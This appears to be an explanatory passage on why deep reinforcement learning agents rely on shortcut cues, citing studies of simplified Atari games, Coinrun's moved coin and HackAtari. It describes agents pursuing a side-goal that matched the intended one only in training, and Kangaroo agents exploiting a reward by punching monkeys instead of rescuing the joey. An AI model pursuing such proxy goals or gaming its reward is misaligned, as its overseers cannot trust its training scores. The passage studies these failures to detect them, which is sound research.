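A drop in score on a harder game is weak evidence that an agent relies on the wrong cue, since people do worse on harder games too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on simplified games. An agent that has learned the intended skill should do at least as well on an easier version.

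Object-centred inputs often don't stop agents from relying on the wrong cue. According to TU Darmstadt, current object-centric agents fail on simplified games, and so do deep agents trained on pixels. Delfosse and Blüml give the examples of crossing a road with no moving cars and catching the ball in Pong when the opponent is easier to beat. This agrees with the Freeway results above, where agents using three of the five object-centred inputs never crossed an empty road.

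A 2026 result suggests the format of the object vector is part of the problem. Measuring positions from the player made Derstroff and colleagues' vector agents far more robust to altered games, but the simpler of their two networks only matched the pixel agent. Even the right format gives an agent no basis for choosing between two perfectly matched cues.

### Why this matters for alignment

Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong shortcut as a small example of goal misalignment, which they define as an agent pursuing a side-goal that coincides with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. A high training score doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing, because pursuing either one earns it.

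They compare Pong with Coinrun, a platform game in which the agent is supposed to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the end.

Coinrun is a clearer case of a wrong goal than Pong, because the Coinrun agents still played skilfully but headed for the wrong place. The Pong agents stopped playing well. They may have learned to stay level with the opponent as a goal in itself, or they may have learned to return the ball but estimate its position badly. Either kind of agent would do badly against the lazy opponent, so the test shows that the agents rely on the wrong cue but doesn't show what their goal is.

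In Kangaroo, the fault lies with the reward, which encourages agents to punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. Neither changing the inputs nor improving generalisation would correct that.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are not enough to detect misaligned agents and that researchers also need to vary the game. Object-centred inputs can reveal some failures before anyone runs such a test, but only if the policy is readable. The vector agents that lost every point in Pong also received named objects as input, but a neural network chose their moves, and its perfect score in the original game did not show that it relied on the wrong object.
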